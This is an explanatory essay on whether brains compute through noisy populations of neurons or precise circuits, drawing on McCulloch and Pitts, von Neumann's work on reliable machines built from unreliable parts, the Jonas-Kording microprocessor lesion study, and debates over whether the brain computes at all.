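# Noisy populations or precise circuits: how brains compute, and what the comparison with computers suggests

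## Neurons, logic gates and the two pictures of brain computation

A brain receives signals from the senses, combines them with stored information and sends out signals that move the body. Neuroscientists call this computation. They mostly agree about which cells do it, but disagree about how much it depends on any one of them. In the statistical picture, a brain pools the output of many similar, unreliable neurons, so no single cell or pulse matters much. In the precise picture, computation depends on particular cells, connections and sometimes firing times, much as a digital chip depends on its gates.

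*Cellular computation and cognition* traces today's debates about single neurons to the late nineteenth century, when Camillo Golgi thought the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, was one continuous network and Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that it consists of separate cells. Cajal was right about the anatomy, but that left open how much a single cell contributes to what the network does.

### Neurons and spikes

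The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a figure that Lent (2025) defends against critics of the counting method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Gerstner's *Spiking Neurons* describes the typical neuron in three parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, the cell body combines them, and a long fibre called the axon carries the result away. A synapse is the junction where one cell's axon meets another cell's dendrite or body, and its strength determines how much an arriving signal pushes the receiving cell towards or away from firing. If the total push is large enough, the cell emits a spike, an all-or-none electrical pulse that lasts one or two thousandths of a second and often reaches thousands of other neurons. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so they can carry information only through their number and timing.

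A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. A rate is an average, and Gerstner distinguishes three ways to take it. An experimenter can count one neuron's spikes over a stretch of time. Edgar Adrian did so in the 1920s and found that stretch receptors in a muscle fire faster the harder something pulls on it. But a fly can change course within 30 to 40 milliseconds of a new stimulus, too soon to count many spikes from one cell. The experimenter can instead repeat the stimulus many times and average across the repeats, which gives a rate for every millisecond. No animal can use that method, since a hunting frog cannot wait for the fly to come past again on the same path. What the frog's brain could do is average across neurons. If a pool of N neurons responds to the same thing, and together they emit n spikes within a short time Δt, the activity of the pool is

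A = n / (N × Δt)

and this quantity can follow a change in the world almost at once. The formula treats the N neurons as identical in their properties and connections, which Gerstner calls "hardly realistic", though he allows that a weighted average over unlike neurons may do the same job.

Much of what physiologists know about single neurons comes from repeated trials. They present a stimulus many times, varying one feature, and plot the neuron's average firing rate against that feature to get its tuning curve. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) gives the example of the primary visual cortex, where neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves for the tilt of a stimulus, each peaking at a preferred angle. In many other regions, a single neuron responds to several things at once.

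The same cell responds differently to the same stimulus on different trials, and averaging across trials hides this variability. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* counts the variability as evidence that perception depends on populations rather than single cells. That inference depends on the premise that the variability is noise, meaning variation that carries no information the brain uses. The cell may instead have been responding to something the experimenter did not measure.

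### Gates and artificial units

An electronic logic gate takes in signals that are each 0 or 1 and outputs a single 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. A NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any digital computation by wiring together NAND gates alone, and one misplaced wire will usually change the computation.

The unit of an artificial neural network has something of the gate and something of the neuron. It multiplies each input x by a number called a weight, w, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold θ. In the simplest version, which Breuel, in *Linear Threshold Units*, sets out, the rule is

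output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N > θ, and 0 otherwise.

With two inputs, both weights at −1 and the threshold at −2, this unit is a NAND gate. With 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold just below 1,000, the unit switches on only when every input is on, so one silent input keeps it off. If the threshold is 500 instead, the unit switches on when a majority of inputs are on, and a single input matters only when the others split almost evenly. The same arithmetic can therefore fit either picture, depending on the weights and the threshold.

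An artificial neural network joins many such units, usually in layers, and a training procedure sets the weights from examples. Most modern units output a graded number instead of 0 or 1. Gerstner points out in *What's Different with Spiking Neurons?* that standard network models describe a neuron by its mean firing rate, whereas most real neurons communicate by spikes. Such a network has no spike times, so its design assumes that precise spike timing is unnecessary, which is one of the points in dispute.

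### Who has held each picture

In the statistical picture, a brain function depends on the collective activity of many neurons, and it survives changes, within wide limits, to which cells take part, exactly when they fire and exactly which cells they connect to. In the precise picture, the function depends on specific cells, connections or spike times, and small changes to these break it. Few neuroscientists have accepted either picture in full.

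Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, came close to the precise picture. He had worked on the frog's retina when Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 that its output cells fall into five classes, each responsive to its own pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls that at first he did not believe much of it. By 1972 he had built a general doctrine on such findings, set out in five "dogmas" that Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces. He held that a description of how single nerve cells respond to and influence one another is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". He also held that the senses represent the world with as few active neurons as possible, and that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing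 for an event about as complex as a word can name. In his fifth dogma, however, a high firing rate signals high certainty that the cell's feature is present, which depends on the number of spikes rather than their precise timing. David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, accepted that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but objected that a description of the cells leaves out what they compute and why.

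The rival view is called the population doctrine. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define it as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. They take the phrase from Saxena and Cunningham's *Towards the neural population doctrine* (2019). They also find forerunners in Donald Hebb's "cell assemblies" of the 1940s and in the 1980s work of Apostolos Georgopoulos, who read the direction of a monkey's reach from the pooled activity of many motor neurons. The central idea is the neural state, the list of firing rates of all the recorded neurons at one moment. These rates are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron.

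Describing a population of neurons by its state can change what researchers measure. Ebitz and Hayden report that in an area of the cortex that serves object recognition, the direction of the state from the origin identifies the object in view, while its distance from the origin predicts how well the object will be remembered. That distance reflects activity summed over all the neurons, including those with no preference for the object. A physiologist who studies one tuned cell at a time would have had little reason to add up this activity.

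The term "population" is less clearly defined. In The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, Mark Humphries complains that it usually means whichever cells an instrument happened to record together, a few tens with one method and hundreds of thousands with another. He would prefer to draw the boundaries where groups of neurons only weakly influence each other, but he has no established method for finding them.

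In 2021 the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer recast the quarrel as one about how to explain thought. Their "Sherringtonian" explains thought as Charles Sherrington explained reflexes, by tracing signals from cell to cell along specific connections. Their "Hopfieldian" explains it by the states of a whole population of neurons and how the population moves between them, and treats the connections as a further step, which explains those states. The label refers to the physicist John Hopfield. *Moving boundaries* (2024) describes a memory in his network model as a stable pattern in which all the neurons drive one another's activity.

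Barack and Krakauer illustrate the contrast with monkeys that judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. A Sherringtonian describes motion-sensitive cells that send evidence to a second area, where other cells add it up until they reach a threshold. A Hopfieldian replies that many cells in the second area show no such adding up individually, although their combined activity does. Barack and Krakauer favor the Hopfieldian account of thought but largely accept the Sherringtonian account of the spinal cord and sense organs. They also deny that the dispute is about one neuron versus many, since a Sherringtonian can accept a code spread over a million cells, provided that each cell's role comes from its own connections.

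Others doubt that one has to choose. Langdon and colleagues argue that a description of population states without the underlying wiring cannot predict what an intervention will do, and The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay in favour of the population view, calls the opposition between single neurons and populations a "false dichotomy". The labels don't quite fit the history either. Sherrington also gave the statistical picture one of its best-known images, the brain as a "million-fold democracy", which *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains as an election in which some neurons vote more often than others. And Hopfield's network depends on its wiring, because it stores its memories in the strengths of its synapses, and shuffling those strengths at random would erase them.

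### Five questions in one

Cases like Barlow's rate code and Hopfield's synapses are hard to classify as "statistical" or "precise" because each label combines answers to five separate questions. The last column of the table gives the answers for a computer memory that corrects its own errors.

| Question | Statistical answer | Precise answer | Error-correcting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parts reliable? | No, they err or vary | Yes | Statistical |
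| Is the information spread out? | Yes, over many parts | No, a few parts hold it | Statistical |
| Does exact timing matter? | No, counts are enough | Yes | Precise |
| Does specific wiring matter? | No, only its overall statistics | Yes | Precise |
| Are the units alike? | Yes, and interchangeable | No, each has its own role | Statistical in make, precise in role |

In a scheme that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four bits of data occupy seven memory cells. The three extra cells hold check bits, each of which records whether a particular set of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If stray radiation flips any one of the seven bits, the pattern of failed checks identifies which one, and the circuit can restore it. The design assumes that cells will fail, and no single cell is indispensable. Yet the wires to each check must come from exactly the right cells, and the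 chip reads them on the tick of a clock. An observer who saw only that the memory survives faults might call it statistical, even though its wiring diagram suggests the opposite. In the same decade, John von Neumann took up the harder problem of computing with parts that fail.

### Four tests

Interventions can separate the questions. *Jitter* shifts the time of each spike by a small random amount. If a function survives jitter, it does not need exact timing. *Deletion* removes a part, and a function that survives it does not depend on that part. *Exchange* swaps two parts of the same type, so that each takes over the other's place and connections. If the function survives, the two parts are alike enough to be interchangeable for that function. *Rewiring* redraws the connections at random while preserving their statistics, such as the number of connections per neuron and the spread of their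 strengths. A function that survives rewiring does not depend on the exact pattern of connections. Experimenters can measure reliability without an intervention, by repeating trials.

Suppose one million people vote in a referendum, and 52 per cent vote Yes. Officials shuffle the ballots and deal 1,000 to each of 1,000 clerks, and every clerk misreads one ballot in a hundred. Most of the errors cancel. The clerks will count about 519,600 Yes votes instead of 520,000, give or take about 100, and Yes wins easily.

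The total stays the same if the clerks hand in their tallies a few minutes early or late, if two of them change desks, or if the officials shuffle and deal the ballots again. Removing clerks makes the count less reliable, but only gradually. If 990 randomly chosen clerks go home, the Yes share among the remaining 10,000 ballots will typically differ from 52 per cent by half a percentage point, and the count will give the wrong result less than once in 10,000 times. With a single clerk left, it will be wrong about one time in ten. Engineers call this gradual decline graceful degradation. Even this count has one precise part, because somebody has to add up the 1,000 tallies, and without that person there is no result.

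A combination lock behaves differently. It has four wheels with ten digits and one notch each, and the bolt slides only when the notches line up, say at 3142. If one wheel breaks loose and comes to rest at random, the owner's number opens the lock one time in ten. With two loose wheels, it works one time in a hundred. Swapping the first two wheels stops 3142 from working, although both came off the same production line. Moving every notch to a random digit, still one per wheel, leaves the old number a one in 10,000 chance of working. Timing jitter has no effect, because the owner can turn the wheels at any speed. To fail all four tests, a lock would have to depend on timing, for example by responding to a rhythm of knocks.

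The rewired lock works as well as before for an owner who learns the new number. Brains can learn too, so a rewiring test on an animal needs a rule about how much practice it may have afterwards. The tester must also say which features of the wiring stay the same. In *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026) found that models of spiking networks with different circuit structures can produce equivalent population activity, although each structure still constrains how single neurons behave. Langdon and colleagues describe what may be a natural case. Flies and mice both keep track of which way they are facing through population states that form a ring. In the fly, the neurons also lie in a ring, and researchers have traced the connections that move activity around it. In the mouse, the cells are scattered over several regions, and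 the circuit that produces the ring of states is still unknown.

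## Why the comparison with computers suggests precise circuits

A person who knows how computers work can conclude, without examining a brain, that what it achieves must depend on precise circuits. The reasoning is that the brain computes, and that anything that computes does so by exact steps in specific circuits, where a small fault usually ruins the result.

*Computers, meaning, and consciousness* describes the first premise as the dominant view in cognitive science and medicine. The second premise often accompanies the first. According to *Francesco Battaglia*, a piece by the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study on a neuroscientist there, the idea of a computing brain brought with it a "modular" organization in which every part has a specific function. Most engineers would accept the third premise for an ordinary chip. But the argument works only if "computes" means the same thing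 in the first two premises, and if a fault matters as much in a brain as in a chip.

### Neurons as logic gates

The second premise owes much to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which appeared before electronic computers were in general use. McCulloch and Pitts started from the fact that a neuron either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a statement that is true or false at a given moment. They assumed that a neuron fires whenever a fixed number of its synapses are active together, regardless of what it did before, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. They also assumed that the only significant delay is at the synapses, each of which adds more than half a millisecond, and that the wiring never changes.

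Under these rules, a neuron that fires when any one of its inputs fires computes OR, and a neuron that needs two inputs at once computes AND. An inhibitory input adds NOT. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such neurons can compute any logical combination of statements about which inputs fired and how many steps ago, provided that the combination is false when nothing has fired.

Their worked example is an illusion. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat, but if it stays longer, the person feels only cold. With time counted in synaptic delays, they wrote conditions for two neurons whose firing stands for the two sensations:

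heat neuron at step t = warm receptor at t − 1, OR (cold receptor at t − 3 AND NOT cold receptor at t − 2)

cold neuron at step t = cold receptor at t − 2 AND cold receptor at t − 1

A single spike from the cold receptor makes the heat neuron fire three steps later. Two spikes on successive steps make the cold neuron fire. If the second spike comes one step late, only the heat neuron fires, so this network fails the jitter test. It would also malfunction if one of its few cells died.

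McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that indefinitely many networks with different wiring can realise the same logical expression, so a behaviour does not reveal which circuit produces it. They also knew that real neurons tire and learn. For any network that changes in these ways, they could write down an equivalent one with fixed connections, but they wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They attributed these changes to continuous electrical and chemical processes. Their theorem shows that exact circuits of idealised neurons can compute a great deal, but it leaves open whether brains compute that way.

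McCulloch still drew a lesson that favours precise circuits. At a symposium in Pasadena in 1948, he compared the psychiatrist's position to that of someone who has captured "an alien, or enemy's, machine" without its blueprint. He said that finding out how a nervous system carries out a particular operation requires its wiring diagram, not just logic. He had begun to want more detail from anatomists than they usually supplied.

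### Why a digital machine removes noise at every gate

McCulloch was replying to a lecture by John von Neumann, a mathematician who was then designing computers. The lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, gave the clearest early statement of the third premise. A problem that justified a fast computer took about a million multiplications. Each multiplication, to an accuracy of ten decimal places, took about 1,000 elementary steps on binary digits, so the whole problem took about a billion steps. In a computer these steps form a chain, and von Neumann estimated that at nearly 30 per cent of them, a single error could spoil the entire result. A radar set may also go through billions of steps, but it mostly repeats the same measurement, so one mistake matters only in proportion to its share of the total.

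Long problems could take 10¹² steps, so the chance of an error at any one step had to be well below one in 10¹². An excellent telephone relay of the time failed about once in 10⁹ operations.

Digital circuits achieve much of their reliability by removing noise at every gate. Suppose 0 volts stands for 0, 1 volt stands for 1, and each stage of a machine adds a random error with a typical size of 0.05 volts. If 100 analog stages pass a voltage along, the errors accumulate to a typical 0.5 volts, half the full range. A digital gate instead treats anything above 0.5 volts as a 1 and sends out a fresh 1 volt. The errors no longer accumulate, and a gate misreads its input only when a single error reaches ten times the typical size. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens less than once in 10²³ steps.

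In a digital machine, the digits come out exactly right as long as every component stays within its tolerance. Von Neumann compared this with analog machines, which represent a number by a physical quantity such as a current. An accuracy of one part in 1,000 was easy for them, one in 100,000 was very difficult, and one in a million was impossible with the technology of 1948. The builder of a digital machine can go from three digits of accuracy to six just by adding three more digits.

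The same gates that remove small errors pass on large ones at full strength. If an error pushes a voltage across the threshold, the next gate turns it into a perfect 1, which is then processed exactly like a correct 1. Binary notation can make the error worse. Twenty binary digits can represent any number up to about a million, but flipping the leading digit changes the number by 524,288. Ordinary digital machines therefore tolerate many small disturbances but very few of the large ones, which the third premise is about.

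### Von Neumann's doubts about the brain

Von Neumann did not think that brains dealt with errors in this way. He treated the neuron as a digital part for the sake of argument, but he noted that nerves use their pulses differently. A nerve that reports blood pressure might fire about 125 times per second when the pressure is high and 71 times when it is lower, so the number of pulses conveys the pressure. Counting takes a million pulses to convey a number around a million, while binary notation takes 20, but a missing pulse puts the count off by only one. Von Neumann saw this as giving up efficiency for safety.

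A system can be built from all-or-none parts and still carry its information in a total that no single part changes much, as an election does with ballots. The argument from computers conflates having digital parts with depending on each one. Spikes are digital, but that does not establish whether the brain relies on individual spikes or on their total.

Von Neumann also asked why computers were so fragile. Natural organisms, he said, make errors "as inconspicuous, as harmless, as possible", and repair faulty parts at leisure. Engineers made errors as conspicuous as they could, so that the machine would stop and somebody could repair it, a policy he described as "overcaution, generated by ignorance". They found faults by repeatedly dividing the machine into parts and testing each one. This method works well only when there is a single fault, so they had to catch the first before a second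 arrived.

On this account, fragility comes from how people choose to build and maintain their machines, and a computer need not have it. He gave a numerical example in the discussion. Take a machine that makes one error in every 10¹⁰ operations, and give it a problem with 10¹² operations. It will make about 100 errors, and its answer will be useless. Now let three such machines work in parallel and compare results after each operation. If two agree, all three continue with their value, and if all three disagree, they stop. The system fails only if two machines err on the same operation. The chance of that somewhere in the problem is

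10¹² × 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about one in 33 million. All three machines are still exact digital computers, but the result no longer depends on every step of any one of them. The sum leaves out errors in whatever does the comparing. Von Neumann saw the general difficulty, that a machine which checks another needs checking itself, and he returned to it in the lectures published as von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

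Computer makers mostly improved their parts until faults became rare, which was cheaper than adding redundancy. When a transistor costs almost nothing and hardly ever fails, a manufacturer has little reason to build three processors instead of one. Neurons are far less dependable, so a brain that computed would benefit more from redundancy. The fragility of an ordinary chip is therefore weak evidence about what computation requires.

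Others at the symposium went further. Karl Lashley, a psychologist known for his work on brain lesions, said that nobody who studies organisms ever finds precision. He said organisms' reactions are "statistical in character" and get their accuracy from the activity of enormous numbers of elements. One look at a bookshelf gives a person a rough idea of how many books it holds, but an exact count takes much longer. The biologist Paul Weiss objected that nervous systems keep working after experimenters alter their pathways in ways no designer could have foreseen, and asked whether any machine could do the same.

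Von Neumann thought a precise machine could survive disturbances its designer had not specifically foreseen. An electrical machine, for example, might work as long as every resistor stays within 10 per cent of its design value. It would then survive any disturbance that keeps the resistors within those limits, so the designer has to foresee only the general kind of error. This is a good reply to Weiss. It also weakens a common argument for the statistical picture, because a precise machine with wide tolerances can look just as resilient as a pool of interchangeable parts.

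In his last work, von Neumann favored the statistical view more firmly. As *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts, he was preparing lectures for Yale when he became terminally ill, and they were published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). In them he argued that a brain running long chains of arithmetic would soon produce nonsense, because later steps in a long calculation amplify early errors. Computers carried ten or twelve decimal places for this reason, but nerves that fire between 50 and 200 times per second can convey only two or three.

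He inferred that the brain must use short chains of steps and do many things at once. He noted that the retina reorganises an image in just three successive synapses. He called the brain's system of messages statistical because their meaning lies in how often pulses occur, and he suggested that statistical relations between the pulses of different fibres might also carry information. In his account, this system trades arithmetic accuracy for reliability. But his evidence came mainly from sensory nerves, where physiologists had already found rate codes, and it could not show that the rest of the brain works the same way.

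Von Neumann also thought the brain's wiring could be important. In his 1948 lecture he considered how people recognise one shape as like another, and doubted that anyone could state the rule in a practical number of words. He suggested that the simplest description of the rule might be the connection pattern of the visual brain itself. If so, the details of the wiring would matter a great deal, even in a brain that uses statistical messages.

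### Faults in a simulated chip

Experimenters can check the third premise on a real design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor from the first generation of home computers and video games. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate the chip running games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which kept it switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

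Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. The remaining 1,565 could each be disabled without stopping any game. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total.) Just over half of the single faults therefore stopped at least one game. That makes the chip fragile, but the third premise still needs the word "usually" because many faults stopped none.

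The test was also easy to pass because it checked only the first frame of the game. Deleting one of the 1,565 transistors could still have ruined a later frame, and some may have seemed unnecessary only because the game had not yet used them. A very precise machine can therefore pass the test with a part deleted, even if no other part could take over its work.

Jonas and Kording were more interested in the 186 transistors whose deletion stopped only one game each. A neuroscientist with results like these might conclude that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. They call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors perform small, general operations, such as part of an addition, and one game happened to need an operation that the others did not. A deletion shows that a function needs a part under the conditions of the test, but not what the part does. Jonas and Kording thought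 lesion studies would be more informative if the experimenter could isolate one computation, or control exactly which instructions the chip was executing. The problem is worse in brains, because other regions can take over from damaged ones.

Measurements of activity also explained little about how the chip processes information. Some transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five examples that Jonas and Kording give had no direct part in setting it. Analyzing all the transistors together, as population researchers do with neurons, revealed patterns that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, and averages over regions of the chip resembled brain recordings, so an observer could easily have mistaken the precise circuit for a statistical one.

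Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, which are analog and work much more slowly but do far more in parallel. Their study of a chip shows that ordinary experiments may fail to distinguish noisy populations from precise circuits, but it can't establish which description is true of a brain.

### Why brains might be digital anyway

Bill Softky, a neuroscientist known for work with Christof Koch on irregular firing, defended the view that brains are digital in *Are brains analog, or digital?* (The Register, 2005). He estimated that at least 90 per cent of the bandwidth neurons use is digital, since a pulse is either there or not. He accepted that brains must weigh probabilities, which are graded quantities, but spreadsheets and music players also represent graded quantities with digital parts. He expected brains to do the same, because digital parts are efficient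 and modular.

If every stage of a circuit cleans up its signal, an engineer can add another stage without worrying about errors from the earlier ones. Brains might benefit in the same way when they evolve a new area. But von Neumann's pressure nerve also has digital elements, and its code is less efficient in exchange for being safer against errors. So even if Softky is right about the elements, the code can still be statistical.

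The psychologist Randy Gallistel and Adam King offer a more ambitious defence in their book *Memory and the Computational Brain*. They start from what animals remember. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then walks straight home, so it has to keep a running record of where it is relative to the nest. *Cellular computation and cognition* explains the wider claim that memory stores facts such as distances and amounts, which associations between events cannot capture on their own.

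Gallistel and King conclude that the brain needs an addressable read-write memory. "Addressable" means that other processes can find a stored value by its location, and "read-write" means that they can use the value and replace it. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* accepts their argument and contrasts two abstract machines. A finite-state machine can remember only by being in one of its states, while a Turing machine can also store symbols on a tape and recover them.

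If the ant distinguishes 1,000 positions from east to west and 1,000 from north to south, a machine that used a separate state for each location would need a million states. A read-write memory could hold both coordinates in 20 binary cells and supply them for a new sum at every step of the walk.

According to *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, Gallistel holds that the storage mechanisms in current neuroscience could not plausibly provide such a memory, so neuroscientists will have to discover something radically new. In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2021) complains that they still rely on John Locke's theory of mind when they look for the physical trace of memory, a theory that predates information theory and computing machines.

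Nagle, Stevensen and Ball (2021), in *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition*, reply that addressable memory is a feature of one computer design, the von Neumann architecture, and that there is little evidence for it in natural cognition. Gallistel and King had argued that activity circulating in loops of neurons dies away too soon to store anything for long. Nagle and colleagues think this underestimates what network models have already done. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) accuses Gallistel and King's book of attacking a straw man, since most cognitive neuroscientists already believe that brains represent facts about the world. It adds that nobody has shown that the known mechanisms are too weak. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* defends network models of the ant but grants that something like Gallistel's claim must hold for more sophisticated cognition.

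Gallistel and King are right that an animal that navigates by adding up its movements has to store and update quantities somehow. But their conclusion would support only part of the view that brains compute with precise circuits. The memory would need an exact way to reach each value, but it could survive the loss of any one cell, as Hamming's seven cells can. And if the values turned out to be stored in molecules inside neurons, the precision might be in those molecules, and the wiring between neurons could be less exact.

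### Whether the brain computes at all

Critics of the first premise often begin with history. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* places the computer in a long line of comparisons between the brain and the latest technology, and quotes the philosopher John Searle, who mentions Leibniz's mill and Freud's hydraulic systems. The failure of these older comparisons is a reason for caution, but it does not show that this one fails. Cooperrider (2026) introduces an interview with the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, *Why the brain is not a computer*, by calling the analogy enormously productive and asking whether it may also have led scientists astray.

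Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, has a more specific objection. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he separates what a system achieves from how it achieves it. For example, if a box of gas has a heater that sets the temperature T, a gauge on the box shows the pressure P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, V the volume of the box and R a constant. The box has computed a function, but it has not followed an algorithm, because it doesn't go through a sequence of separate instructions.

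This example shows the main weakness in the argument from computers, which is that "computes" can mean two things. If it means only that a system turns inputs into the right outputs, brains may well compute, but so does the gas, whose pressure is an average over countless molecules and depends on no particular one, so the second premise is false. If it means following exact steps in specific circuits, the second premise is true by definition, but the first premise already assumes the conclusion.

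Brette thinks that brains do not follow algorithms. He compares a row of dominoes, which fall one after another, with a tent, whose fabric, poles and ropes all respond together when someone pushes it. He argues that a brain is more like the tent because its neurons interact continuously with one another and with the world. That would count against exact steps, but exact structure could still matter, since a tent can collapse when it loses one pole.

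Brette's other complaint is that a computer needs somebody to program it. In *Brains beyond computers*, Brette (2026) finds it ironic that cognitive scientists expelled God from the study of the mind and then described the brain as a machine, something that somebody makes for a purpose. 王 (2026), in the Chinese feature *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), explains how Brette applies this to the networks of McCulloch and Pitts. These can carry out any logical operation if someone sets the connections to suitable values, but nobody sets the synapses in a brain, which change by themselves as it works. Brette also rejects the reply that evolution is the programmer, because evolution has no goals and writes no instructions.

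This is a fair objection to calling the brain a general-purpose computer. It is weaker against the precise picture, which concerns how much a function depends on particular connections, however they arose. Brette's views show that someone can reject the computer metaphor without accepting the statistical picture. According to the same feature, in 2015 he criticised the theory that neurons convey information by their firing rates. Middlebrooks (2026) reports in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* that his alternative is to explain cognition through the processes and behaviour of living organisms.

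Researchers still disagree about whether brains compute. *What makes computation possible in brains?* (The Transmitter, November 2026) presents Nima Dehghani's attempt to formalise how computation can arise in physical systems, including brains. *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (The Transmitter, 2026), published two weeks later, brings together the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela to debate whether to use the word "computation" for brain activity at all. Agreeing on the word would not settle how much brains depend on exact circuits, because a box of gas and a microprocessor both compute in the broad sense, but only the microprocessor can stop working because of a fault in one tiny part.

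## How unreliable parts can make a reliable machine

In five lectures in January 1952, von Neumann addressed the errors that his calculation for three computers had left out. He assumed that every part of the machine, including the parts that check other parts, fails with probability e at each operation, independently of the rest. He asked how reliable a machine built from such parts could be, and how many parts it would need.

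Uncorrected errors eventually erase the information. One of his examples is an element that remembers a single bit by repeatedly sending it back to itself. If it makes an error in one cycle out of 200, the chance that it still holds the right bit is 68 per cent after 100 cycles and 50.3 per cent after 500.

### Voting when the voter can fail

The simplest remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. Suppose each copy errs with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. The total is

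3p² − 2p³

so copies that err once in 100 times give a vote that errs only about three times in 10,000.

The part that takes the vote can also fail. The output is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails:

output error = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

If the voter and the three copies each err 1 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Voting still helps when the copies are less reliable than the voter. If the copies err 10 per cent of the time and the voter still errs 1 per cent, the first vote reduces the error to 3.7 per cent. Voting again, on the outputs of three copies of that arrangement, reduces it to 1.4 per cent, and with further rounds it settles at 1.03 per cent. More rounds can never reduce the error below the voter's own error rate, because the final output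 always comes from a single voter.

Voting does not help if the voter itself fails too often. When p, the chance that each copy errs, is close to one half, a perfect vote among three copies moves the error rate 1.5 times as far from one half. If the voter fails with probability e, its failures multiply that distance by 1 − 2e. The vote therefore reduces errors only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) is greater than 1, which requires e to be below 1/6, and the same limit applies to every smaller p. If e is 0.2 and the copies err 5 per cent of the time, the output errs 20 per cent of the time after one round of voting, 26 per cent after two and 30 per cent after three, and the rate approaches 50 per cent with further rounds.

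Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, extends the calculation to larger votes. A vote among five copies can help as long as the voter fails less than 23 per cent of the time, and with 101 copies that limit rises to about 44 per cent. The error rate of the final output still cannot fall below that of the last voter.

Computing is harder than repeating a vote because the inputs to a working gate usually carry different signals, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. The parts that check for errors can also fail, a problem that Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared to the old question of who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann proved that a network can keep its errors under control if it triplicates and votes at every step, but his proof needed e to be below 0.73 per cent, and the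 number of parts triples with each step from input to output. A calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann's second scheme, which he called multiplexing, avoids the need for a last voter by replacing every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit. If at least 93 per cent of the wires are active, the bundle stands for 1, and if at most 7 per cent are active, it stands for 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each gate becomes a set of N gates, each taking one wire from each incoming bundle.

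Suppose two bundles of wires both stand for 1, each with 95 per cent of its wires active, and feed into a set of perfect NAND gates. If the wires pair up at random, both inputs are active at about 90 per cent of the gates. The other 10 per cent switch on, although the output bundle should stand for 0. One operation therefore nearly doubles the error, from 5 per cent to almost 10, which is already enough to count as a malfunction.

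A restoring stage therefore follows each computing stage. In its simplest form, it consists of N majority gates that each read three wires of the bundle. If a fraction a of the wires is active, the fraction after the restoring stage is

3a² − 2a³

which is the voting formula again, now applied to a fraction of wires. It turns 10 per cent into 2.8 and then 0.2, and 90 per cent into 97.2 and then 99.8. Any fraction below one half moves towards 0 and any fraction above it moves towards 1, much as a digital gate turns a slightly wrong voltage into a clean one. The formula works only if the three wires err independently, so von Neumann shuffled the wires between stages to keep copies of the same error from reaching the same gate. Noise that many neurons share would break this assumption.

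For his detailed estimates, von Neumann built everything from NAND gates, with one layer of N gates to compute and two more layers to restore the signal. If each gate fails more than 1.07 per cent of the time, no bundle is large enough to make the result reliable. He worked out the case in which each gate fails once in every 200 operations.

| Wires per bundle | Chance that one operation fails |
|---|---|
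| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

(An editor's recalculation gives chances up to five times higher, which hardly changes the bundle size that a machine needs.)

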